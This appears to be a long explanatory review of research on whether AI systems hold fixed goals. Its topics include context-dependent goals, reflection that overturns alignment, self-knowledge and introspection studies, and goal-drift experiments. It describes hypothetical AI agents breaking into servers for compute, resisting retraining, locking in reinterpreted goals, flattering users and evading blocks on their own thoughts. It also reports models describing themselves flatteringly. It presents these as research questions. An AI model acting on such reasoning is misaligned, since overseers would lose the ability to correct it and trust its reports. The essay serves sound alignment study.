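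Another weakness of a reward model is that a planner searching for the highest score tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 5, and the model's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring plan will score about 8.2 but still be worth only 5, and a plan truly worth 7 would usually lose to it. The harder the planner searched, the more its choices would reflect the model's errors. It might then act incoherently instead of skillfully pursuing an alien goal.

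A learned goal can still be fixed, however. If the designers stop updating the reward model after training, the machine has a permanent utility function that nobody wrote down, similar to the goal nobody chose in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story. If they keep updating it, a machine that foresees the changes may try to control the examples it receives. A learned reward model therefore removes the wrapper only while learning continues and the machine does not interfere with it.

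### Goals that depend on the context

An AI could also be very good at pursuing goals without pursuing the same one in every context. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, MacDermott distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts from a system whose goal, if it has one, depends on the context. He thinks that high capability requires only the second kind of system, and that the first kind is much more obviously dangerous.

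They discuss an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project. It needs more computing power, and it could get some by breaking into a server. MacDermott thinks the AI might know how to do this and still never consider it, because it has learned to plan with the methods researchers normally use. A system may use only some of what it knows when it plans. For example, it might choose chess moves by searching ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect.

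Gillen doubts that the two stay separate in a system that does original research. Such a system must constantly notice what it lacks, think of places to find it, and try another when one fails. It would learn this pattern in thousands of different situations, and looking for processors is another case of it. He claims that any genuinely new project has more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than the break-in does. If the AI can manage those steps, he expects it to think of the server too.

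MacDermott replies that learned abilities can have odd gaps. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but unable to name her son when given only her name. He also imagines an AI that training rewards for working in the style of a particular researcher. He expects the style to affect which ideas occur to the AI without becoming one of its goals, so the AI might keep missing good strategies. Gillen expects that, over six months, the AI would notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and would practise having them. They disagree largely about whether such gaps would survive a long effort to solve a hard problem. Gillen also thinks that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection, but the two did not get to discussing this.

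In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes two ways an AI might combine two goals. In a weighted compromise, it always cares about both and trades one off against the other. In an "if-else" compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and the other in the rest. His example of an if-else compromise is a company that maximises profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck nearby. A company that weighed profit against disaster relief would also donate to relief elsewhere or plan for future disasters, and this one does neither.

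A small neural network seems to have learned a goal of this second type. Its trainers rewarded it for finding cheese in virtual mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. Kokotajlo describes its goal as going to the top right and, once there, getting the cheese. This is good evidence that training can produce a conditional goal nobody intended, but the network is too simple to be much evidence about whether the condition would survive in a system that could examine its own behaviour.

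Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined AI that could do the work of human research engineers. Their estimates were 80, 90 and 80 per cent for if-else compromises, and 40, 90 and 80 per cent for weighted compromises. An AI could have both, so the figures do not have to add up to 100. The forecasters say they are extremely uncertain about these guesses.

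They also think an AI's goals might be consistent only in situations like those in its training. People with the same everyday values often disagree about strange thought experiments, and one person's answer may depend on the question's wording. In unfamiliar situations, an AI might likewise pursue goals with great skill that nobody could have predicted it would have.

A wrapper-mind's goal can have conditions. For example, "go to the corner, then get the cheese" could be its fixed outermost goal. MacDermott's proposal differs from the wrapper-mind only if no single process compares what the AI wants in one context with what it wants in another.

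### Observations that would favour each side

The two views lead to different expectations about capable systems:

| Situation | Expected if one fixed goal is in charge | Expected if goals depend on context or keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| During one task, the system gets a cheap chance to help with an aim it pursues elsewhere | It takes the chance | It often misses the chance |
| It meets a situation unlike any in training | It pursues the same outcome by new means | Its aim is hard to predict |
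| A trained habit obstructs a long project | It finds and corrects the habit | The habit often persists |
| New training would change what it pursues | It resists, if it foresees the change and can interfere | It often lets the change happen |
| It becomes more capable | A single goal explains its behaviour better across contexts | Different contexts still call for different explanations |

MacDermott and Gillen both think a capable AI could complete a long research project, so success at one would not settle the matter. It would be more informative if the AI repeatedly found and used methods its training had never covered, such as breaking into the server, whenever they helped. MacDermott's view would gain support if the AI did equally original research without using such methods, provided that nobody had specifically trained it to avoid them and it was not avoiding them just because it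 might be caught.

The fourth row can also mislead. A wrapper-mind without a self-model would let new training change its goal, and a system with context-dependent goals might resist training if one of those goals was to stay unchanged in that context. Researchers could learn more by looking inside the network. MacDermott suggests a small version of such a test, in which researchers train a network to carry out some complicated procedure and then train it to answer "blah" whenever "blah" appears in the prompt. If the network handles the new case with a separate shortcut, training can add exceptions without changing the main procedure. If the network instead modifies the main procedure, that would be some evidence for Gillen's expectation that one general process takes over the special cases.

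## What may happen when an agent starts to examine its goals

A system whose goals depend on context could behave well for years without comparing what it wants in one context with what it wants in another. Gillen suspects that its goals would not stay that way once it reflected on them. In 2024 the AI safety researcher James Lucassen argued that the ordinary skill of abandoning a failing plan could lead an AI to examine its highest-level goals, and that its good behaviour might then break down.

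### Alignment that need not survive reflection

Roughly speaking, an AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers want. Lucassen calls an approach to alignment "reflective" if it is meant to produce alignment that lasts even when the AI examines its own values, and "unreflective" otherwise. He thinks most current work is unreflective. For example, developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This made GPT-3 friendly more often and harder to provoke into bad behaviour, but nobody learned from it what GPT-3 would value after thinking about ethics for a very long time.

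Unreflective alignment comes in degrees, since a model can withstand more or less pressure before it misbehaves. People usually treat reflective alignment as all or nothing, because an AI's reflection leads either to the intended values or to different ones.

Lucassen's best guess is that the unreflective approach is more promising. An AI with reflectively stable values would keep them, so its designers would have to get those values right the first time. If they wanted an AI that accepts correction, its willingness to be corrected would also have to survive reflection, and nobody has found a reliable way to arrange that. Unreflective alignment avoids both problems, but some "forbidden thoughts" would make the AI misaligned if it had them, so developers who rely on this approach need a way to prevent those thoughts.

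### How a failed proof could lead to the highest goal

Lucassen's argument has four premises:

1. Long tasks require "stepping back", which means giving up an approach that isn't working and returning to the higher goal to choose another.
2. An AI that learns this skill will probably apply it very widely.
3. The most natural form of the skill also applies to the AI's highest-level goals, so the AI will examine those too.
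4. Examining them will upset alignment that was never built to survive it.

A planner can't finish a long task if it never steps back from an idea that is going badly, or if it steps back so readily that it drops every idea before it can lead anywhere. People step back constantly, often without noticing. In Lucassen's example, someone leaves a set of maths problems to get a snack, gropes for the light switch, starts feeling along the wall methodically, and then fetches a phone to use as a torch. Because so many different tasks exercise this skill, Lucassen expects it to generalise more widely than most skills.

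Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe an agent's plan as a stack of goals in which each item serves the one above it. A research agent might have this stack:

- Do what the developers intend
- Finish the user's research project
- Prove a certain lemma
- Try a proof by induction

If induction fails, the agent removes the last item from the stack and tries another method. If it finds a counterexample to the lemma, it also removes the lemma. The paper proposes a general rule that the agent should step back when replanning from some item on the stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If it steps back before then, it wastes time working out the same plan again, and if it waits longer, it spends that time on a plan it will abandon.

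This rule can apply to the higher items as well as the lower ones. Suppose the agent would drop "do what the developers intend" if it thought about that item. Dropping it would change nearly everything the agent does next, so under the rule it should step back, even if the proof is going well. On this account, the agent had behaved well partly by mistake, because it had never checked its belief that its work served its highest-level goals. Correcting the mistake would make it better at planning but also misaligned.

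No real agent would replan from every level before every action, because that would be slow and take a lot of computation. Lucassen and colleagues expect more capable agents to come closer to this rule without following it exactly.

### Early tests of stepping back

The same paper tested whether language models follow anything like this rule. The experimenters told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted each solution at intervals to ask the model whether it should change its approach, then compared its answers with the point where it actually switched. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer "yes" only at that point. GPT-4 became more likely to answer "yes" shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

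This is slim evidence. The experimenters meant to use only equations that cannot be factored, but two of their printed examples can be. One is 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, which GPT-3.5-turbo correctly factored to get 13 and 3 before recommending a different approach. The answers also varied noticeably with the wording of the question, and the experimenters had to choose a wording arbitrarily. Both models are now several generations old.

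In a second test, models chose repeatedly between three levers with different average payouts. None reliably settled on the best lever, and no GPT-4 variant was consistently better than the others. Neither test examined whether a model that reconsiders its method will also reconsider its goals, which is the step in Lucassen's argument that most needs evidence.

### Why people rarely question their highest goals

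Lucassen regards people as a counterexample to his own argument. They step back well enough within tasks to do useful research, but they are much worse at stepping back from their lives as a whole. They follow default courses of action and spend years on projects that have lost their purpose. If AI systems have the same weakness, developers might need only a limited ability to read an AI's thoughts to keep it on track, perhaps even when it is cleverer than people.

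Gillen thinks this comparison is less reassuring than it looks. He once stayed on a neuroscience degree for a couple of years after proper reflection would have shown him it was useless for his goals, but he points out that people also leave such paths all the time. More importantly, people usually step back and reconsider because something has failed. Most life plans are fairly easy and seldom fail outright, so people have little reason to question them. Developers want AI to do very difficult work, where it will often fail completely and so will often have to reconsider what it is doing at a high level.

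Lucassen accepted the point. He had started to reply that failures in his alignment research never made him question whether he should be doing it at all, but then realised this wasn't true.

The difficulty of the work could greatly affect how often an agent reconsiders the top level of its stack. Suppose the stack has five levels, and one failure in ten at any level leads the agent to reconsider the level above. One failure in 10,000 at the bottom would then lead it to reconsider the top. With 20 failures a day at the bottom, this would happen about once every 500 days for a single agent, and about twice a day across a thousand copies. If the work were so hard that half of all failures led the agent to reconsider the next level up, a single copy would reconsider the top more than once a day.

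The more an agent reflects, the more forbidden thoughts there are to catch, but Lucassen does not think this rules out the unreflective approach. Developers could train an agent to notice its recent, low-level mistakes quickly, treat the ability to notice high-level mistakes as dangerous, and restart the agent whenever it got stuck. One objection is that an agent will never be very good at solving hard problems if it cannot notice its older mistakes.

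Blocking an agent's thoughts about its goals may also fail or do damage. Lucassen proposes a test in which a model has to find the prime factors of 20 while the experimenters prevent it from writing "10". The model could get around this block by writing "ten", and a similar model might get around a block on thoughts about its goals. If the block works, it may gradually weaken the agent's general ability to step back and reflect, which the agent needs for its work.

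### What would upset the agent's good behaviour

The procedure that Lucassen and colleagues write out always keeps at least the top item on the stack, because any planner needs something to plan for. Stepping back is therefore a form of instrumental reflection. If the agent's final goal really were to do what the developers intend, stepping back would give it no reason to stop obeying. Lucassen's argument implies a risk to obedience only if obedience serves some other goal, or if the agent has several top-level goals that it has never reconciled.

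Lucassen thinks trained systems will be in the second position. Unless designers make an AI consistent, he expects its goals to be a set of conflicting rules of thumb, much like people's moral intuitions. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Many of them say that the difference between pulling and pushing shouldn't matter. People who try to resolve such conflicts usually look for a simple principle that covers many cases, rather than making the smallest possible change, and they can end up with views very different from their original ones.

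He imagines giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict, and asking it to settle on a stable set of values. He expects that it would mostly refuse to choose. If someone could force it to choose, the outcome would depend on the relative strengths of tendencies that nobody had deliberately balanced, and might surprise everyone.

There is some evidence that models' moral judgements are inconsistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested frontier models on four conditions for coherent moral verdicts, such as responding more strongly when the stakes are higher. No model met all four conditions in all three of the paper's scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.19 to 1.00, and a model could score near the top in one scenario and near the bottom in another. This is evidence that the conflicts exist, but not that a model would want to resolve them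 if it noticed them.

Lucassen and colleagues tested that second claim with the card game Dominion. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they preferred in every pair from a set of six, and looked for circular preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the experimenters showed GPT-4 one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle, it agreed every time, across six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept its cycles. A preference between cards is only a means to winning the game, so GPT-4 gave up nothing that mattered by changing it, and it might treat a conflict between honesty and kindness very differently.

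The paper offers two interpretations of GPT-4's more consistent preferences. More capable models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, although no theorist has managed to describe such a set. Or they may be moving toward resisting correction, and this would show only once almost all their inconsistencies are gone.

Gillen agrees with most of Lucassen's argument but finds the part about internal conflict weak. He suspects that the need to reconcile one's values is a human trait that most other minds would lack. He thinks the problem comes from ordinary errors in what the AI learned in training. Suppose an AI learned to respect a safety rule only in situations where it was easy to obey. When every permitted approach to a hard problem fails, the AI searches more widely and may consider cases where the rule, as it learned it, does not apply. This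 can happen even if its values don't conflict. If Gillen is right, making an AI's values consistent would not prevent this problem, because consistent values can still be wrong.

Lucassen himself calls the argument fragile because all four premises have to hold. He also distrusts claims that an AI must think in some humanlike way to gain a certain ability. He remembers such claims as usually wrong, though he admits he could not find an example when he looked.

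### A language model that asks why it follows instructions

Seth Herd (2025) raises a similar worry in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, based on how language-model agents handle requests. He imagines a future agent called SuperClaude, which is about as capable as a smart person and very well behaved. A user asks it to evaluate a product, so it sorts through reviews to find the genuine ones. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was doing that. It concludes that it needed the reviews to judge the product, and that it was judging the product because the user had asked. It may then hand over its results, or it may go on to ask why it does what users ask.

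Herd sees no sharp line that would keep the agent from questioning the user's request. Only something like a label distinguishes that request from the subgoals the agent set for itself. Its training has also taught it to work out the purpose behind a task, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose often does the wrong thing. He accepts that an agent gains nothing by questioning a final goal if the only possible result is losing that goal. But a neural network stores its goals imprecisely across its weights. Since neither the agent nor its developers know exactly what those goals are, the agent has a reason to find out.

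He lists many conclusions that SuperClaude might come to, including these:

- It should be helpful, harmless and honest, as its developers intended.
- "Helpfulness" only ever meant acting on suggestions in the preceding text, and it can write those suggestions itself.
- Preventing harm matters most, so it should force people to be safe.
- It must finish its current report at all costs, and any later change of goal is a threat to the report.

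Reasoning could lead an agent to the less welcome conclusions because it takes the agent beyond the situations it met in training. When a stranger asks someone for five dollars, that person may wonder what to do if it happens a hundred more times. Similarly, an agent might ask how its values would apply if it ran the world, and training would have had little chance to correct its answer.

Training on long tasks penalises an agent for wandering off task. Herd expects this pressure to fade once the agent stops wandering during training, so the agent would learn to stay on task only just well enough for familiar situations. This training also teaches the agent to persist with whatever goal it has, including a bad one. Developers could train an agent not to think about its top-level goals, but they would still want it to think carefully about subgoals and about what users mean. If the agent also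 had a lasting memory, a single lapse might have a lasting effect, because the agent could store its conclusion about its goals and act on it from then on.

### Changing a goal or finding out what it is

A commenter on Herd's post doubted that a language model could reason its way out of following instructions. People can ask whether they want to get thirsty, but they cannot decide to stop getting thirsty. Similarly, a language model can reason about producing one piece of text after another, but cannot choose not to do it. The commenter thought training might have built instruction-following into models almost as deeply, though a model might still misinterpret its instructions.

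Herd replied with the example of hunger strikers, who still feel hungry but act on a goal they have adopted by reasoning, sometimes until they die. He distinguishes the goals that an agent explicitly states and acts on from those implicit in its structure, which the agent may be wrong about. After this exchange he replaced "changing" with "re-interpreting" in many parts of his post, but kept "changing" in some places because an agent could come to believe that its top-level goal was something entirely different.

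Suppose an agent believes that its final goal is to follow instructions, but its training has left it with the goal of winning approval. The two goals have always led to the same actions. If the agent discovers its actual goal and begins to flatter its users, its self-model has improved and its final goal has stayed the same, although its developers will say that the goal has changed.

The usual argument for goal preservation applies only when an agent's goal would actually change. An agent that thinks it is correcting a mistake about its goal expects to get more of what it wants, so it has no reason to resist the correction. Goal preservation therefore does little to protect developers from an agent that reinterprets its goal, even drastically.

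An agent that examines its goals might even make the result permanent. Herd suggests that an agent with several open-ended goals will eventually notice that they compete for its time, and so have a reason to rank them and stop its later self from changing the ranking. He had hoped that an agent would use this process to lock in the goal its developers intended. He now thinks the agent would first want to be sure which goals mattered most, which could start the examination that worries him. When he prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to think at length about its goals in one conversation, the model raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them.

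Another commenter wondered whether the change might be less deliberate, a kind of epiphany in which a shifting context leads the agent to feel it has found what it wants to do. Experimenters could look for both kinds of change by giving a model slightly contradictory goals and watching whether and how it settles on one over a very long conversation. The results would be easier to interpret if the model also had a simple way to restore its earlier balance of goals, since a model that had made a considered choice should refuse to use it.

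### Desires about desires

The standard model of a rational agent does not account for some of what may happen when an agent examines its goals. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward (2025) treats self-reflection as one of four parts of self-awareness, along with knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, and learning about oneself by introspection. Self-reflection in this sense is the ability to take a more objective view of one's values and how one came to have them, and to change as a result. In 2025, Ward knew of no work that tested AI systems for this ability.

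He connects it with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of what makes someone a person. Frankfurt held that persons have second-order desires, such as a gambler's desire to stop wanting to gamble. This desire gives the gambler a standard, separate from the urge to gamble, for judging that urge. A paperclip maximiser has no such standard for judging its own goal.

Ward says that self-reflection seems to go beyond the usual framework, in which an agent maximises a fixed utility function. Second-order desires alone do not force this conclusion. The gambler's utility function could give a low score to futures in which the urge to gamble remains, just as Bostrom allowed for an agent whose final goal was to become compassionate. The framework runs out when reflection alters the function itself. One would then need a rule such as

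uₜ₊₁ = R(uₜ, what the agent has considered)

where uₜ is the agent's utility function at time t and R describes how reflection changes it. The standard model in effect assumes that R leaves u as it was. Ward asks for a theory of how such changes would happen, including the conditions under which an agent would end up maximising a single utility function. He also asks whether reasoning within one conversation could be enough to change an AI's goals, or whether the AI would have to go on learning.

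### Better goals or worse ones

Reflection could repair an agent's goals or ruin them, depending on the rule R. For example, an agent might give a weight of 0.7 to winning its users' approval and 0.3 to being honest with them. If it also wants to be the kind of agent that cares mainly about honesty, reflection will lead it to reduce the first weight. If it instead wants its goals to be as simple as possible, it may drop the smaller weight and care only about approval. The agent could make either change without any error in reasoning.

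| | Reflection improves the goals | Reflection worsens the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training left a flaw that the agent can recognise as one | Training produced good behaviour that depends on not looking closely |
| Standard the agent judges by | What its developers meant, or a second-order desire to be good | Simplicity, or whichever tendency is strongest |
| Unfamiliar cases | The agent treats them as reasons for caution | The agent extends a rule far beyond the cases it fits |
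| Afterwards | People can still check and correct the result | The agent protects its new goals from correction |

Human experience gives some reason for optimism, since a kind ten-year-old seldom grows up to be a cruel adult, however much she thinks about her values. Herd attributes this partly to the brain's mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which keep working while she reasons. Language models have no such mechanisms, and Herd thinks this leaves them freer to reason themselves into new interpretations. Training may have given them habits that serve a similar purpose, but nobody knows how well those habits would withstand a long argument.

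*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that the stated values of six models changed little when the models repeatedly modified themselves in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, from the first version onwards, and no model developed values that favoured deception or harm. But the study recorded what the models wrote about their values and did not measure their behaviour. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary through more than a hundred rounds of changes, and a blind judge could not tell the new versions from the ones before them, so its values may have stayed the same because it was hardly changing anything.

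How people treat an AI could also affect whether it endorses its goals on reflection. Ward points out that an agent able to examine how it got its goals might find that people had imposed them by overly coercive means, which would give it a specific reason not to endorse them. Restrictions that keep an agent from thinking about its goals might therefore make it less likely to endorse those goals if it ever starts to examine them.

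## What language models know about their goals and how stable those goals are

A language model can examine or defend its goals only if it has some idea of what they are. Most chatbots will say they want to be helpful and honest, but they could have learned to say this from the many descriptions of AI assistants in their training text, without knowing anything about themselves in particular. Experimenters get around this by giving a model a new tendency without ever describing it, then asking the model about it.

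### Describing behaviour that training never named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can put into words behaviour that their training examples only showed. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran the experiment on open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples, in three settings:

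- *Lotteries.* The model learns to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The experimenters then ask whether it prefers risk or safety.
- *Code.* The model learns to write programs with security holes, and then says how secure its code is.
- *A word game.* The model learns to get another player to say a word such as "ring" without saying it itself. It then answers questions about which word it wants to hear.

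The models described themselves correctly in all their answers about lotteries, 85 per cent of those about code, and 66 and 56 per cent of those about the two words in the game. They were least accurate about the tendency closest to a goal, which was getting someone to say a particular word, such as "ring".

A very small change to the network was enough to produce these results. Bozoukov and colleagues left the network's original weights W alone and trained only a correction to one layer:

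h = (W + α·BA)x

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, α is a scale, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers and the correction only 8,000. Adding a single fixed vector to the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) produced almost the same self-descriptions.

This makes the models' self-knowledge look more limited. If the same push makes a model choose gambles and say "risk" when asked, its self-description will be correct even if it never considered its choices. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were also nearly unrelated, and each worked on the other's questions only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suspect that the models adopt separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing a unified awareness. The models still have more self-knowledge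 than an agent without a self-model, which could not describe its tendencies at all. But the experiment does not show that they connect their descriptions with what they will do later, as a goal-preserver must.

If a model knows its own behaviour, its description of itself should change when the behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 samples of insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves in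 several ways. The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness.

| Most recent training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers, after the wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code, after the insecure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 model versions, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79. After retraining on trivia, the self-ratings fell much further than the behaviour scores. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten answers to each harmfulness question. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might also call itself evil because that is the wrong answer, though this explanation is less natural for the code models.

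A self-aware agent that wanted to preserve harmful goals would have a reason to hide them from anyone who could retrain it. These models readily described themselves as harmful, so they do not behave like such an agent.

### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Fine-tuning can give a model one strong tendency, which may be easier to describe than the uneven habits it acquires in ordinary training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models know those habits. They used nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects. Others covered bias, lying under pressure and tool misuse.

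Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict their own rates and correlated the predictions with what the models did, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour.

| What the model had to go on | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
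|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53. A model's predictions had a correlation of 0.19 when it was given its own past results, compared with 0.28 for a different model given the same results.

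The models differed in ways they could have known about. On tests of whether agents follow a policy, about 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, compared with about 4 per cent on tests of which subjects models find hard. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

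Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small advantage. Some of the safest models behaved too uniformly on the agent tests for anyone to score their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether those models had recognised that they were being tested.

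The earlier study *Looking Inward* (2024) was more hopeful, finding that models trained to predict properties of their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this work concerned a model's response to a single prompt. The computation that produces a response may contain the information needed to predict it, but no single computation contains the rate at which a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations. When they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict it, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

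These results are compatible with those from fine-tuning because Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly overall, while Blandfort and Pawar asked which situations bring out a tendency within one model. Similarly, a person may know that she is shy without knowing at which of twenty parties she would speak up.

A model that describes itself from general knowledge of AI assistants can still use that description as a premise in its reasoning. It may reason from "my goal is to help people" when training has left it with a different goal. Such a model might work hard to protect a goal it doesn't have, so it fits neither the agent without a self-model nor the self-aware goal-preserver. Ward describes the opposite failure, in which an AI knows that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates but sends none because it doesn't know it is one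 of those systems.

### Noticing an internal state

A model that knows little about its habits may still know something about what is happening inside it as it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models by planting a state in the network and checking whether the model noticed. To plant "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the activations during another conversation, in which the model was told that someone might inject a thought.

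Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials, even when the injection was at a suitable strength and place in the network.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its state is accurate.
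- The description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- This influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- The model registers that it is in the state before or while it describes it.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the word is now likely. A fixed vector that makes a model say "risk" could satisfy the first three criteria in the same way. A model needs a further step to report that it notices something unusual, but Lindsey acknowledges that such a report is only indirect evidence.

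Another of these experiments concerns intentions, which are closer to goals. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it did not belong, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word.

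Later work has replicated the basic effect in open models but found it inconsistent. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the injected concept, and tended to guess common, concrete ones. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a large Qwen model was 88.6 per cent accurate when its prompt included a document about introspection, but a similar document cut a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

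*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates where the ability comes from. Macar, one of its two lead authors, reports that the models never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked the ability. It appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants and was strongest when they answered in that role.

These models can sometimes represent a fact about their current processing, which AIXI and other agents without a self-model cannot do. But an injected thought about bread is temporary, and to protect a goal, an agent has to represent something that will still guide its actions in the future. These results therefore do not show that the models protect their goals.

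### Drifting away from an instruction

A developer usually gives a language model its goal in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. The goal then exists both as words in the prompt and as the model's trained disposition to respond to such words. Experiments on goal drift change the model's behaviour during a long run while its weights stay the same.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models run a simulated investment fund in steps of one quarter. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails from stakeholders and news articles then contained pressure to pursue the other goal, but no order to change. If, without this pressure, a model put 80 per cent of its available budget into stocks that suited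 its assigned goal, and with it 60 per cent, its drift score was 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Instructing the models to pursue their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

That prompt worked less well when the model first had to pursue profit as a means to lower emissions and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with 64 such steps. Models were also more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already owned than to buy new ones.

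Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted simply because the instruction was far back in the context. Adding a long run of one repeated token after the instruction caused little drift. Replacing the model's earlier replies with nonsense caused more, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, so the copying explanation is tentative.

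At the end of each run, the experimenters asked the model what its goal was. In a large majority of runs in the hardest setting, GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions. An instrumental goal had in effect replaced the assigned one, and the model reported the new goal as its own. This case most resembles the agent without a self-model, which can lose its goal as a side effect of its own actions, except that GPT-4o mini could describe the goal it ended up with.

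Newer models drift less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with a more explicit prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In a separate test, they let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions.

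| Model | Pressure alone | After taking over a drifting run | After the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept the goal | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept the goal | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended thinking | Kept the goal | Usually drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal |
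| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking | Kept the goal | Recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually adopted the new goal |

A model that takes over such a run has GPT-4o mini's trades in its context where its own would normally be, so it may infer its goal partly from trades that appear to be its own. A self-aware model trying to preserve its goal would compare the trades with that goal and correct course, as GPT-5.1 did. But GPT-5.1 also switched to a new goal as soon as the prompt changed, so it was following its current instructions rather than preserving a particular goal.

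Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after the prompt changed, which makes them look more like goal-preservers in the last column. But nobody told them about the change, and Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had overlooked it or chosen to ignore it. Both models also drifted when they took over GPT-4o mini's run, which suggests that they followed the pattern in their context in both cases.

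Results also varied with the task. When the models had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from a drifting agent. In every test, the models chose between just two goals, and the correct action was fairly obvious.

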